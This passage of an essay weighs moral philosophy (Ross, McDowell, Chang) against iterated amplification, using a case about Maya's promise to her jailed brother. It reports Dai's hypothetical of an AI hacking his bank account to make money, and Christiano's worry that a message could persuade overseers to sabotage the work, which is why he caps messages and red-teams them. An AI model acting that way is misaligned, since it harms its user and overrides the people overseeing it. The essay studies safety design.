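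Changing the questions can sometimes remove an interaction. Brown considers a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. He gives a virtuous, happy person a score of 6, a virtuous, unhappy one 4, a vicious, unhappy one 2 and a vicious, happy one 0. Happiness adds 2 for the virtuous person and subtracts 2 for the vicious one, so it has no fixed score. But the philosopher Graham Oddie noticed that the view becomes additive if one asks whether the person is virtuous and whether they get what they deserve. Virtue then scores 4 and getting what one deserves scores 2, which gives the same four totals.

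Adding up separate answers does not work for Maya's promise. Of the four combinations of promise or no promise with lie or no lie, a promise without a lie scores 5 and the others score 0. Two independent yes-or-no questions can give additive scores only if the four cases divide into two pairs with equal totals. Here, the pair that includes the 5 always totals 5 and the other totals 0. Oddie proved that no view with this pattern, one combination above three equal ones, can be scored additively. The root could ask the single question "Is Maya bound by a promise?", but then one node would need both facts and would have to work out how they interact.

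### Putting the right weights on the scale

Tucker gives the strongest reply to Dancy's kitchen-scale objection to weighing. He points out that physical weight depends on context too. Three children weigh less in space than at home, but in either place their combined weight is the sum of their separate weights there. He argues that the weights of reasons likewise add once context has fixed them. Maya's promise weighs 0 because of the lie, and the lie is not itself a reason, so the total is 0 without any interaction term.

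Tucker limits which considerations may be weighed. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain cools the runner. Tucker replies that heat and rain matter only because they make the run miserable, so the misery should be weighed instead of the weather. Reasons may also fail to add when they come from conflicting plans. Someone deciding whether to pay a $25 toll to cross a bridge into town may want to have dinner with friends and see a film there. If both are at the same time, the two reasons do not add, although a node asked about either one would correctly report a reason to cross.

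The scale must also count nothing twice. Tucker compares double counting to weighing the top 60 percent of a phone and then the bottom 60 percent, which counts the middle 20 percent twice. Two of Maya's replies may overlap like this. Suppose that the wrong of deceiving her father scores 6 points for telling and his claim to know scores 7. If 4 of the first 6 points come from his claim to the truth, the correct total is 6 + 7 − 4 = 9, but a root that adds the replies gets 13. If his grief and her brother's shame together scored 10 for silence, the mistake would change the verdict from silence to telling. Giving both nodes the full story does not prevent this, since each has scored its own consideration correctly. If both nodes leave out the overlap, the total is too low, 2 + 3 = 5.

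The case of Bert and Ernie raises a similar difficulty. Tucker says that each benefit weakens the other, so that each weighs 9 when both men benefit, for a total of 18. But a node asked how much Ernie's benefit adds, given that Bert will get his, would naturally answer 8, as would the node asked about Bert. The root would then add these and get 16 instead of 18. To report 9, a node has to work out that the pair is worth 18 and divide by two.

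Dalia Drai, one of the philosophers Tucker answers, objected that a holist can make a scale agree with any verdict by choosing the weights afterwards. Brown proves something like this for value. In the example taken from Kant, he uses parts such as "this person is not both virtuous and happy". If the four kinds of person score 6, 4, 2 and 0, the corresponding parts get −2, 0, 2 and 4. Each kind of person has the three parts that rule out the other kinds, and those three add up to the right score. For the virtuous, happy person, 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. But nobody could have assigned these values to the parts without knowing the four totals. Brown replies that he is asking only whether the numbers can match. He agrees that explaining the wholes by such parts would be implausible, and writes that "evaluation should proceed from a position of more information, not less."

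Tucker accepts that people often judge the act first and work out the weights from that judgment, but he replies to Drai that they have to do this consistently over many cases. In one of his examples, a man can save either his wife or two strangers. Tucker argues that the marriage makes her life weigh more for him, rather than being a separate reason to save her. He thinks it would be absurd for the husband to reason that he should save the strangers if he would lose only his wife, but should save her because he would lose his marriage too. If the marriage makes her life weigh more in this case, it must do so in other cases. Tucker also thinks it doesn't matter that people may know the verdict before the weights, since scientists can see a table before they know anything about its electrons.

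This is a reasonable defence of a theory about what makes an act right. It helps less when the root has no verdict yet and must derive one from the weights. Weights worked out from clear cases could help with a hard one, but only if nothing in the hard case changes them in a new way. Tucker's account requires that only a limited number of facts can change a weight, which particularists deny.

A root can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about the considerations one after another, as Christiano and colleagues allow H to do. Each node receives the considerations already scored and returns how much its own adds. Bert's benefit scores 10 and Ernie's, given Bert's, scores 8, for a total of 18. Maya's promise scores 5 for silence, and the lie, given the promise, scores −5, for a total of 0. The node considering her father's claim to know leaves out whatever the node considering deception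 has already counted. Ten considerations need only ten questions, because each score includes the interactions with earlier considerations. This arrangement is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither Tucker nor Christiano and colleagues propose it for moral questions. However, the tenth node has to compare the whole case with and without its consideration. That can be easier than judging the case from nothing, but it is no longer a small part of the problem.

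The nodes would also have to use the same units. Brown notes that sums of values keep their meaning if everyone changes the unit together, but not if the zero point moves. Nodes working separately have no shared unit. One might give the brother's shame a 6 on a scale where 10 is the worst embarrassment imaginable, while another gives deception a 6 on a scale where 10 is murder. Before the root can add these numbers, someone who considers both must decide how much shame for the brother is as bad as deceiving a dying father.

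## Who weighs the duties when they conflict?

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, held that no general rule can settle a question like how much a brother's shame matters compared with deceiving a dying father. Like the advocates of amplification, he thought people can recognise the separate duties in a case, and he held that they can be certain each one counts. But he denied that anyone can deduce from those duties what to do.

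### Ross's duties

Ross listed these prima facie duties, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity, which means keeping promises and also not lying, since anyone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes to tell the truth
- reparation for one's own past wrongs
- gratitude for what others have done
- justice, which means preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve
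- beneficence, or improving other people's lives
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

When these duties conflict, a person has to study the situation as fully as possible and form an opinion about which is more pressing.

Maya's original promise might not create a conflict for Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* recounts a case from his critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, in which a rich miser poses as a pauper and gets someone to promise him $100. Ross answered that the promise is void because they were talking under an implied contract to tell each other the truth. Maya's brother broke the same contract. The conflict returns if she promised again on the phone after learning of the lie. She would then have a duty of fidelity to her brother, a duty of fidelity to her father not to lie to him, and a duty not to hurt either of them.

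Ross compares moral judgment with geometry to explain why the duties are certain and the verdict is not. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area, and keeping a promise is likewise prima facie right whatever else is true of the act. But whether an act is actually right depends on its "whole nature", because almost every act has some features that count for it and others that count against it. Ross also compares moral judgment with judging a poem. A reader may find some of the poem's qualities beautiful and others not, but nobody reaches a judgment of the whole poem by reasoning logically from those qualities.

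Ross describes the right act as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This resembles Tucker's scale, but Ross found no general rules for estimating how binding each duty is in a given case. Instead he quotes Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." Ross says this perception should follow the fullest possible reflection on the act, and that even then it is highly fallible.

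Critics objected that this leaves people with no principle for deciding. Ross replied that his rivals have the same problem. Moore held that people should always produce the most good, but a follower of Moore who has to choose between knowledge and pleasure can offer only an opinion about which is better. So a tree built by utilitarians would also need someone to weigh the goods, unless they recognised only one kind.

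### Handing the weighing to someone else

Maya's root could try to delegate this decision, as it delegated everything else, by asking a sixth subquestion, "Which is weightier here, her promise or her duty not to deceive her father?" The node that receives it needs the whole story, because the strength of each duty depends on the story. It also needs the first five replies to avoid repeating that work. But then it has the same information and the same question as the root. If it delegates the question too, the next node is in the same position, and so on indefinitely.

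Splitting the weighing into smaller comparisons doesn't stop the regress. Suppose one node finds that the promise outweighs the father's claim to know, and another finds that it outweighs the duty not to deceive him. The claim and the duty together might still outweigh the promise, so somebody has to consider all three.

Christiano and colleagues accept part of this, because they leave the value judgments to the person who combines the subanswers. They see this as an advantage because nobody has to write down a complete statement of human values before training starts. They hope X will learn the value judgments as it learns everything else, and eventually help to aggregate considerations too. A final copy of X could receive the question with the subanswers, and should do better than a copy given only the question.

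This ends the regress, because the final copy answers without sending subquestions to other copies. But X learns to weigh duties by imitating final answers that H gave or that H′ predicted H would give. If a trained X weighs duties well, it therefore learned its standard from cases where a person weighed them.

The paper's experiments do not show how well this would work. In one puzzle the program standing in for H combines two subanswers by adding them, and in another it adds one to a distance. Training took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program per puzzle, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. If the examples were moral cases, a person would have to weigh each one.

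### Indivisible or too large?

A judgment can be impossible to divide and still be easy for one person to make. Someone can tell in a second that a joke would be out of place at a funeral, though they couldn't split that judgment among five helpers. Checking a year of a company's accounts is too much for one person to do in fifteen minutes, but it is easy to share out. Amplification can handle both kinds of task. It fails when a judgment can't be divided and is also too large for one person to make in fifteen minutes, so the regress does no harm as long as one person can complete the last step in that time.

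The five replies in Maya's case fit easily into the root's fifteen minutes. If each is half a page and a page takes two minutes to read, the root spends five minutes reading and has ten left to think. Twenty replies of the same length would take twenty minutes to read. Four intermediate nodes could then each condense five replies into half a page, and the root would read for four minutes. This is safe if the intermediate nodes only shorten what they receive. If they also weigh the considerations in their own group, they will miss interactions with the other groups.

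Shortening has drawbacks too. Ross notes that any act has countless correct descriptions. Someone who posts a borrowed book back to a friend has wrapped a parcel, given postal workers a little work, and kept a promise. Only the last description explains why the act is right, so a good summary would leave out the postal workers. But Ross adds that nobody may dismiss a feature of an act as irrelevant without considering it first. In a tree, much of this dismissal is done by the people who write the summaries, before anyone weighs the duties.

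The nodes' answers may also leave out how strong a duty is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thought that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more than a promise to go to the theatre with friends, and that a casual promise binds less than others. If a node reports only that Maya's promise binds her, the root lacks the information it most needs. Asking each node how strongly a duty binds, as well as whether it does, would fix this.

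Other omissions are harder to prevent, because a node doesn't know what its duty will be weighed against. Suppose Maya's brother said on the phone that he wanted to tell their father himself after his release. This hardly affects whether the promise binds her, so the node considering the promise might reasonably leave it out. But the brother's wish matters a great deal when the promise is compared with the father's claim, since the father will probably die before then. The root can ask a follow-up question, but only if it suspects that something is missing.

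Ross's account of good judgment suggests a sensible way to divide the work, although he had no such scheme in mind. Many people can share the reflection before the decision by gathering facts, identifying duties and working out how strong each one is. One person then weighs the duties by perception. A larger tree of subquestions can prepare that person better, but it does not improve their weighing of the duties.

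### Taking a vote

Several judges could weigh the duties independently, with the majority deciding. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a related aim of Christiano's, reliability amplification, which is to combine agents that are right, say, 80 percent of the time into a group that is right almost always. If three independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512 and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With five judges, the figure is about 94 percent.

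The calculation assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, but copies of one person share that person's blind spots. Suppose that 15 percent of cases mislead every copy in the same way, and that in the other 85 percent each copy is right about 94 percent of the time. A single copy is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but the majority of three is right only about 84 percent of the time, and adding more copies can never raise that above 85 percent. These figures are invented, and experiments would have to measure how far the errors of real copies overlap. HCH consists of copies of one person, who would probably share more mistakes than judges with different upbringings and moral views.

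Voting can also make things worse. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time on some kind of question, a majority of three is right about 35 percent of the time. In arithmetic, people can check the answers to find out whether judges are right more than half the time, but they usually cannot do this for moral questions.

Voting does not divide the weighing, because each of the three judges still has to consider the whole story and all the replies and reach a verdict. Doing the same indivisible job three times may be worth the extra work, but it does not help with a case that is too large for one person.

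### Making the duties more specific

In 1990, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that people could resolve many conflicts by specifying their norms, which means making them more precise until they no longer clash. The trouble with weighing by intuition, he wrote in a passage quoted in Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, is "not its unattainability but its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding."

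Specification would suit a tree well. Maya might replace "Keep your promises" with "Keep promises of secrecy, but not by lying to someone who asks directly about their own child." The nodes would then have only factual questions to answer, namely whether she promised secrecy, whether her father asked directly, and whether she could keep the secret without lying. The root would apply the norm to their answers.

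But someone else might replace "Do not deceive people" with "Do not deceive people, except to protect a secret that a relative in trouble has entrusted to you." This norm is just as precise, and it gives the opposite verdict. Richardson would choose between them by asking which fits better with the other norms a person accepts. A tree could divide some of that work, with one node comparing a proposed norm with the rules on medical confidentiality and another comparing it with what people think about lying to the dying. The results may well conflict, and then someone has to judge which norm fits best overall.

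Bioethicists have argued over this for decades. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built the field's most influential textbook around four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Furlan reports that they relied on weighing in the first few editions, then later avoided most conflicts by specifying the principles, and kept weighing for the rest. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, Beauchamp says there is "no escape from the exercise of judgment" when principles conflict, though principles still limit which judgments are acceptable. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) contends that specifying and weighing both depend on some view of what is good and bad for people, which the four principles don't supply. *Balancing in ethical deliberation* (2006) argues for weighing, partly because it shows the reasoning behind a decision most clearly.

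That last argument matters for amplification because part of the appeal of a tree is that people can read the transcript. From a transcript with only a specified norm and some facts, readers can see how the norm was applied, but not why anyone chose it over its rival.

Specification does have one advantage for a tree. A norm can apply to thousands of cases, so a group of people could spend weeks on it, whereas a root has fifteen minutes. How much this helps depends on how often new cases fall outside the existing norms. Furlan defends the uncodifiability thesis, that no finite list can include every exception to moral principles. If he is right, someone will always have to weigh some conflicts.

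### Ranking the duties in advance

Several philosophers have proposed putting principles in a fixed order, so that people satisfy the first completely before they consider the second. John Rawls ranked basic rights above the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and H. Tristram Engelhardt ranked autonomy above beneficence. Robert Veatch ranked principles that don't concern consequences above those that do. A root with such a ranking would have almost nothing to weigh, because it would check whether the highest duty applies and go on to the next only if that duty left the matter open.

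Ross's examples show that a fixed ranking of duties fails because it ignores how much is at stake on each side. Suppose the duty to keep promises ranks above the duty to relieve distress. Then someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose must keep the appointment, even if they could prevent a serious accident by missing it. If the order is reversed, any small relief of distress justifies breaking the most solemn promise. Ross also considers a case where keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another. He thinks the promise should stand, but that a much larger gain could justify breaking it.

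Ross did allow some general comparisons. He thought the duty not to harm people is usually more binding than the duty to help them, and he would not kill one person to keep another alive. Furlan reports that the philosopher David McNaughton sees this as a failed attempt to rank the duties, which leaves people to decide case by case.

A rough order of duties could still be useful in a tree of subquestions. The root might follow the usual order unless the answer to a subquestion showed that the stakes were unusually lopsided. A crude rule may go wrong less often than a hurried person, and fixed formulas have outperformed expert judgment in some experiments. But the root would still have to do a little weighing to judge when the stakes were lopsided enough to depart from the order.

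### When neither side is weightier

So far we have assumed that one of Maya's duties is weightier, even if nobody can tell which. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that sometimes neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good. Her simplest example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now, and neither does. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the better of the two. But you may find that adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was and still no better than the sorbet, in which case the sorbet and the original pie were not equally good.

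Chang says that such options are on a par, meaning that they really do differ, but the difference doesn't favour either one. She thinks this is typical of choices between careers or places to live, where the options are good to roughly the same degree in very different ways. She denies that the difficulty is always ignorance, since people can struggle to choose between desserts even when they know how each one tastes to them.

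Maya's two options might be on a par as well. To find out, she could imagine that her brother would mind a little less than she expected, which would make telling him slightly better. If she still cannot say that telling him is better than silence, the two options were not equal.

An additive score cannot represent parity, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another. Voting can also hide parity. Suppose the options are on a par, but some habit of thought makes each copy of the weigher choose telling 52 percent of the time. One copy's answer is close to a coin toss, but if 10,001 copies vote independently, the majority will almost always favour telling, and a small habit will look like an overwhelming moral consensus.

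Not everyone accepts that parity exists. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that the argument fails to rule out that "better than" is vague. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, criticises a different argument of Chang's, which moves from an easy comparison to a hard one through a series of small changes. He thinks it is probably a version of the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Chang replies to the appeal to vagueness that if it were simply indeterminate what to do, it would always be rational to decide arbitrarily, which doesn't explain why such choices are hard.

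The dispute affects what a tree should do. If Maya's choice is hard because she lacks information, more nodes may help. If it is hard because of vagueness or parity, they won't, and the root should report that neither option is better. On Chang's view, Maya can then commit herself to one of them, such as being honest with her father, and so create a reason she did not have before. A root cannot do this for her, because the commitment has to be her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) similarly describes the central case as a person or group working out what they themselves ought to do, though it allows that people can reason morally on someone else's behalf.

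Training could hide the difference. If H felt obliged to give Maya a verdict and chose telling, X would learn that telling is the right answer and repeat it to other people in her position. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the program could return a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, but the researchers excluded those replies when they measured whether X had mastered a task. For moral questions, "neither is better" may be the correct answer, and X can learn to give it only if H is willing to give it too.

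## Can moral know-how be passed on in written messages?

Ross took from Aristotle the idea that the last step of a moral decision rests with perception. If they are right, the person at the root of Maya's tree knows something about how to act that isn't in any of the five replies. The people at the other nodes have this know-how too, but they can share it only in writing. Some philosophers think nobody can write such knowledge down as a set of rules. A critic of amplification adds that people may be unable to use it when they see only part of a task.

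### What a wise person knows

Aristotle called this knowledge *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes it as what a good adult has and a nice child lacks. Both mean well, but the child often hurts people he wants to help, because he doesn't yet know what is good for them or how to bring it about. Practical wisdom usually comes only with experience. It includes seeing that one feature of a situation matters more than the others, or is the only one that matters. In an example close to Maya's case, the entry says a wise person won't hide a hurtful truth from someone who really needs to know it in the belief that hiding it is for that person's own good.

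McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as someone who can reliably tell what kindness requires in each situation, and he calls this sensitivity a sort of perceptual capacity. A kind person must also be able to tell when the important fact is that someone has a right to something, which is sometimes so even though respecting the right will upset someone else. McDowell concludes that kindness, fairness and the other virtues are all aspects of a single sensitivity. If so, a root can't send kindness to one node and fairness to another as separate specialisms, because each node would need the whole sensitivity and enough of the case to use it. This last step is an inference, since McDowell was not writing about divided work.

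He also denies that a virtuous person decides by balancing reasons for and against. When courage requires someone to stay, the reason for staying silences the danger, so the danger gives them no reason at all to leave. Suppose that Maya's root asks what she herself would lose by telling, and a node correctly replies that she would have a miserable conversation. A wise Maya might not see that as any reason to keep quiet. But the root receives it as one more item on the list, and the reply doesn't show that it should count for nothing.

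### Why rules run out

McDowell thinks that no set of rules, however subtle, can capture everything virtue requires. He expects cases to turn up in which applying the rules mechanically strikes their author as wrong, even though the author hasn't changed their mind. He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. Furlan defends this view, the uncodifiability thesis, in bioethics.

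McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to challenge the idea that a wise person must either be following an unstated rule or be making a fresh decision each time. A pupil learns to extend the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. He continues correctly as far as 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and thinks he is going on in the same way. Nothing he did earlier ruled this out. He may even have said "I'm adding 2 each time", but he had applied those words to only a finite number of cases, and he thinks they fit the new ones too.

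McDowell thinks teachers can be confident that pupils will write 1002. But in his view this confidence rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what, and a written rule works only for readers who have that sense. If even arithmetic depends on this sense, he argues, it is a prejudice to insist that moral judgment must follow a formula to count as rational.

The shared sense also explains how so little moral teaching can be enough. A parent shows a child what to do in a few cases and says something about why, and the child learns to handle new ones. The examples carry an unspoken "and so on", which McDowell says depends on the cooperation of a hearer who has "cottoned on".

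Iris Murdoch thought that seeing a situation accurately takes moral effort, because people's own needs and fears distort what they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as calling the enemy in moral life "the fat relentless ego". Her remedy, which Timothy Chappell develops, is to practise attending carefully to things other than oneself. The nodes in a tree depend on the attention of whoever describes the case to them. If Maya dreads the conversation, she may honestly describe her father as frail and easily upset, when a less frightened daughter would have noticed that he is trying to settle his affairs. Every node would then reason from her description, and none could observe him directly.

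### Rules made of virtue words

McDowell's argument was part of a wider reaction against an ambitious idea of moral theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers at the time hoped for a code that would settle the right action in every case and that even a reader without virtue could apply correctly. As medical ethics grew in the 1960s and 1970s, more and more philosophers agreed on the general rules but still took opposite sides on controversial cases. Many therefore gave up the idea that a reader without good judgment could apply the rules correctly.

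Critics complained that virtue ethics gives no guidance except to imitate a good person. Rosalind Hursthouse replied in 1999 that the names of the virtues and vices supply plenty of rules, such as "Do what is honest" and "Do not do what is uncharitable". She calls these v-rules. The words for vices are especially useful because there are so many of them, and each names a different fault to avoid, such as being tactless, disloyal, short-sighted, grudging or presumptuous.

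V-rules would make good subquestions. "Would it be disloyal to her brother to tell?" probes deeper than "What would telling cost her brother?", and "Would it be cowardly to stay silent?" could reveal something about Maya that the original five questions miss. But a node needs moral judgment to answer them. Not every act that disappoints a brother is disloyal, and no definition short enough for a message will let a node work out which ones are. The virtues can also seem to conflict, as when it would be honest to tell a hurtful truth but kind to keep quiet. Virtue ethicists often reply that a person with practical wisdom will see that the conflict is only apparent, but this reply again relies on the reader's wisdom.

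So Hursthouse's reply doesn't refute McDowell, but it shows that people can convey a good deal of moral content in a few words, as long as the reader has had a moral education too.

### Nobody in the tree works from a rulebook

Virtue ethicists and their allies often attack "mechanical" rule-following, and *Virtues and rules* lists the attack among the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. It doesn't apply directly to HCH, because each node is a person with a full moral education who answers questions using their own judgment rather than a rulebook. The nodes are also copies of the same person, so they share a sense of what is similar to what more completely than any two friends do, and an "and so on" should work between them if it works between anyone.

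The loss happens in the messages. Some of what is lost is plain fact, such as the brother's lie, and the root can fix this by sending the fact. Other things are harder to send. When her brother rang, Maya may have had the impression that he hoped she would refuse. She could write "I think he wanted me to say no", but a node that reads this hasn't heard his voice and can't judge whether she heard it correctly. Information is also lost when nodes send answers back up. A node may see that it would be cruel to tell the father this evening but report only the conclusion. The root must then take it on trust or ask for reasons that the node may be unable to give.

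In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the copies are of X, the AI in training, rather than of a person. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* warns readers against imagining humans at the nodes and recommends imagining a helpful AI assistant instead. McDowell's account of teaching assumes a common human nature and a shared way of life, which a machine may not have. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing how people use words like "disloyal", so it may follow many of the hints that a person would. But this doesn't show that it will keep using these words as people do in a case unlike any it has met.

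### A skill that needs the whole task

When OpenAI introduced iterated amplification, it said that one basic assumption of the method is that a person given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components of it. In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that this assumption fails for some important skills. Of the arguments in writing on AI safety, his is the closest to the philosophers' objection.

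Dai's main example was translation. Someone who has learned a foreign language from thousands of sentences cannot say how they translate. They read a sentence and a translation comes to mind. If ten nodes each receive a few words of the sentence, nobody reads the whole sentence, so nobody can use the skill. Dai thought that being a good assistant involves a similar skill. An assistant has to work out what a request means and how to balance it against the person's values, using a sense of other people that introspection cannot fully reveal. An assistant assembled from fragments would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice that it had misunderstood them.

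His concern was whether an AI would remain helpful and keep its user in control, which Christiano calls being corrigible. But balancing a request against someone's values is partly a moral judgment, so his argument adds to McDowell's claim that wise people can't reduce what they see to a formula. If moral judgment resembles translation, wise people who receive a case in pieces may not see what they would have seen in the whole case.

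In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits Dai with the translation example and accepts that some abilities can't be broken down. He proposes "to go on breaking tasks down anyway" and let the system lose those abilities. Its translations will get worse, and after enough rounds it may know no French and be able only to recommend a French dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system can still reason well enough to recover what it has lost by learning from outside sources, including human experts.

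### Ten words at a time

Christiano accepts this drawback because he wants the system to be secure. A message, such as a clever argument, might persuade a person and every copy of that person to sabotage the work. He hopes to split every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument, and to test this by searching the simple messages for harmful ones.

Christiano estimates that someone who wrote a test question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. By aiming at likely weak points, they might find harmful messages 10 to 1,000 times as often as with random questions, so their work could be equivalent to checking 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and unsafe at 10³⁰, but isn't sure where in between it becomes unsafe.

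*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) names the two versions of the scheme by the bandwidth of the overseer, the person who answers at a node. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a limited set but can pass longer material to other nodes unread. Saunders calculated that sets of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ messages correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English.

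These limits are severe for a moral question. Ten words are enough for "Dying father asks where jailed son is; Maya promised silence", but not for the brother's lie as well. Thirty-eight would leave room for the lie and perhaps the second phone call, but Christiano feels unsafe at that size. Nodes could still ask about the rest piece by piece, for example whether anyone in the story deceived anyone else. But no node would ever see the whole of Maya's situation, and McDowell and Dai both think that people can exercise this skill when they see the whole situation.

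Saunders also points out that if an overseer can receive only a fixed set of messages, researchers could record the person's answer to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. The objection about rulebooks then applies after all, because the tree's moral judgments would come entirely from a finite table and a fixed procedure for using it. McDowell would expect some of those judgments to strike wise people as plainly wrong. A table of complete cases, each judged whole by a wise person, would be less open to this objection, but a low-bandwidth table contains only answers to short questions.

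Saunders says that people must work out how to reason explicitly before a low-bandwidth system can learn from them, so the system isn't really learning to reason from people. He thinks a high-bandwidth system might not need this step. Its nodes could summarise the relevant factors for a very competent person, who might decide well enough without an explicit theory of how to decide. This is close to the division of labour that Ross's account suggests, and it needs long messages.

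### The argument between Dai and Christiano

Dai and Christiano debated the objection in the comments on Dai's 2018 essay. Christiano thought a tree could translate by asking what each phrase might mean, whether it was an idiom, and whether a proposed meaning fitted the way people use the phrase elsewhere. Dai gave him an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano showed how nodes could list the meanings of each half and then compare the combinations, but said they would have to go much deeper to find the less obvious reading.

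Dai then pointed out that translating in this way requires the nodes to have explicit knowledge of linguistics, which may be harder for a machine to learn than translation itself. Christiano agreed that amplification has this limitation in general. The same difficulty seems likely to arise with moral questions. Many people can tell that Maya's promise no longer binds her, but far fewer could explain why promises bind at all, and a tree of very short questions would need that explanation.

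Christiano suggested that a system could store a person's values as a large branching description. It might record that the person cares mostly about one thing in a certain kind of situation, and that this would change if some other fact held, with further branches to explain each term. He said that people also have only informal ideas of their own values, and improve them as they go. The description could contain a great many exceptions. If McDowell is right, it would still be incomplete, and the system would need some way to recognise cases that its branches don't cover.

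Dai and Christiano also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money and finding that it had hacked into his bank because it didn't know he would think this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence that a reasonably capable AI should be able to avoid. He most wants to prevent an AI from deliberately working against its user. He described Dai's objection as reasonable but not decisive, and accepted that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress if people can't automate it. Dai said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible."

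Christiano's reply may well succeed as a defence of the system's safety, but it concedes much of the point about moral judgment. When a tree that has lost its knowledge of French recommends a dictionary, it directs the user to part of what was lost. The moral equivalent would be to advise Maya to talk to someone wise. That could be excellent advice, but the wise person would then listen to the whole story and judge it as a whole. Dai saw that even consulting outside people is difficult for the system, because showing them large parts of a problem risks exposing them to the harmful messages that Christiano fears, and if it shows them only small parts, their skill is lost again.

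### When a node has to explain itself

A high-bandwidth node has room to give its reasons, and advocates of amplification want it to. Jan Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* (2022) explains how this can go wrong. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It searches through possible sequences of moves, which anyone can follow, and uses a neural network to estimate how promising a position is. The estimate depends on an enormous number of past games, and nobody can trace it back to them. Kulveit thinks human experts also combine steps they can state with a trained sense they can't explain.

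Kulveit argues that when others insist on an explanation, people tend to produce one after the fact. In his example, someone feels that a certain friend wouldn't benefit from learning a popular productivity system. Pressed for a reason, they mention some research they read about on Twitter. When the other person points out that the studies are weak, they give up their good judgment, although it was never based on the studies. Kulveit adds that a Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player.

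The same thing could happen to Maya's root. A node might correctly sense that the father would rather know, but support this with a shaky generalisation about dying people. The root could then spot the flaw and discard the correct answer. The transcript would contain a claim, a reason and a refutation, so it would look like careful reasoning and readers would see no sign of a mistake.

Kulveit's remedy is to report where a feeling comes from and how reliable it has been. The person in his example could say that their sense of the friend comes from about a hundred people they have met on courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time. A node could do this for some parts of Maya's question. A nurse who has often seen families break bad news would know whether the patients were glad to have been told. But there is no comparable record of whether it was right to tell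 them.

Kulveit thinks intuition and explicit reasoning complement each other. Replying to someone who had argued for moral perception over calculation, he said that explicit reasoning can't fully represent human values and that attempts to replace intuition with it lead to bad outcomes. But he also thinks explicit reasoning can show where intuition is likely to be biased, often works better in unfamiliar cases, and is easier to communicate. He wasn't discussing amplification, but in a tree, some nodes could judge the whole case by intuition while others looked for likely distortions, such as Maya's dread of the conversation.

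McDowell describes another way to pass on what one sees. When someone has run out of arguments and is left saying "You simply aren't seeing it", they can sometimes describe the case again, more skilfully, until the other person sees it. This is not proof, but he counts it as a genuine appeal to reason. Suppose Maya has mentioned that her father asks every visitor where his son is, and goes quiet when they change the subject. A node that repeats this to the root may convey the strength of his claim better than a node that writes "He has a strong claim to know."

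A description like that needs more than ten words, and it is close to what Christiano fears, because a skilful description can also make someone see a case wrongly. Keeping messages short to prevent manipulation would therefore keep out much of the moral insight that nodes could offer one another. This conflict follows from combining McDowell's and Christiano's views, though neither discusses it. For moral questions, a tree seems to need long messages and some other protection against harmful ones. Saunders reports that Christiano thought it might be possible to train the distilled model to behave well in the worst cases even if its overseers were insecure, but considered short messages the more likely solution.

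## Who decides which considerations get asked about?

Limits on messages affect how well a node can answer its question, but a node higher in the tree chooses that question. Maya's root chose her five subquestions in a few minutes, and no reply can make up for a question the root left out. Several moral philosophers think much of moral skill lies in choosing what to ask.

### Noticing comes first

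A feature of a situation is morally salient when it stands out as one that matters morally. Lawrence Blum, in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), argues that a person can hold good principles, apply them impartially and deliberate well, and still go wrong because they do not see that the situation raises a moral question. He thinks one of the most important moral differences between people is whether they see morally salient features.

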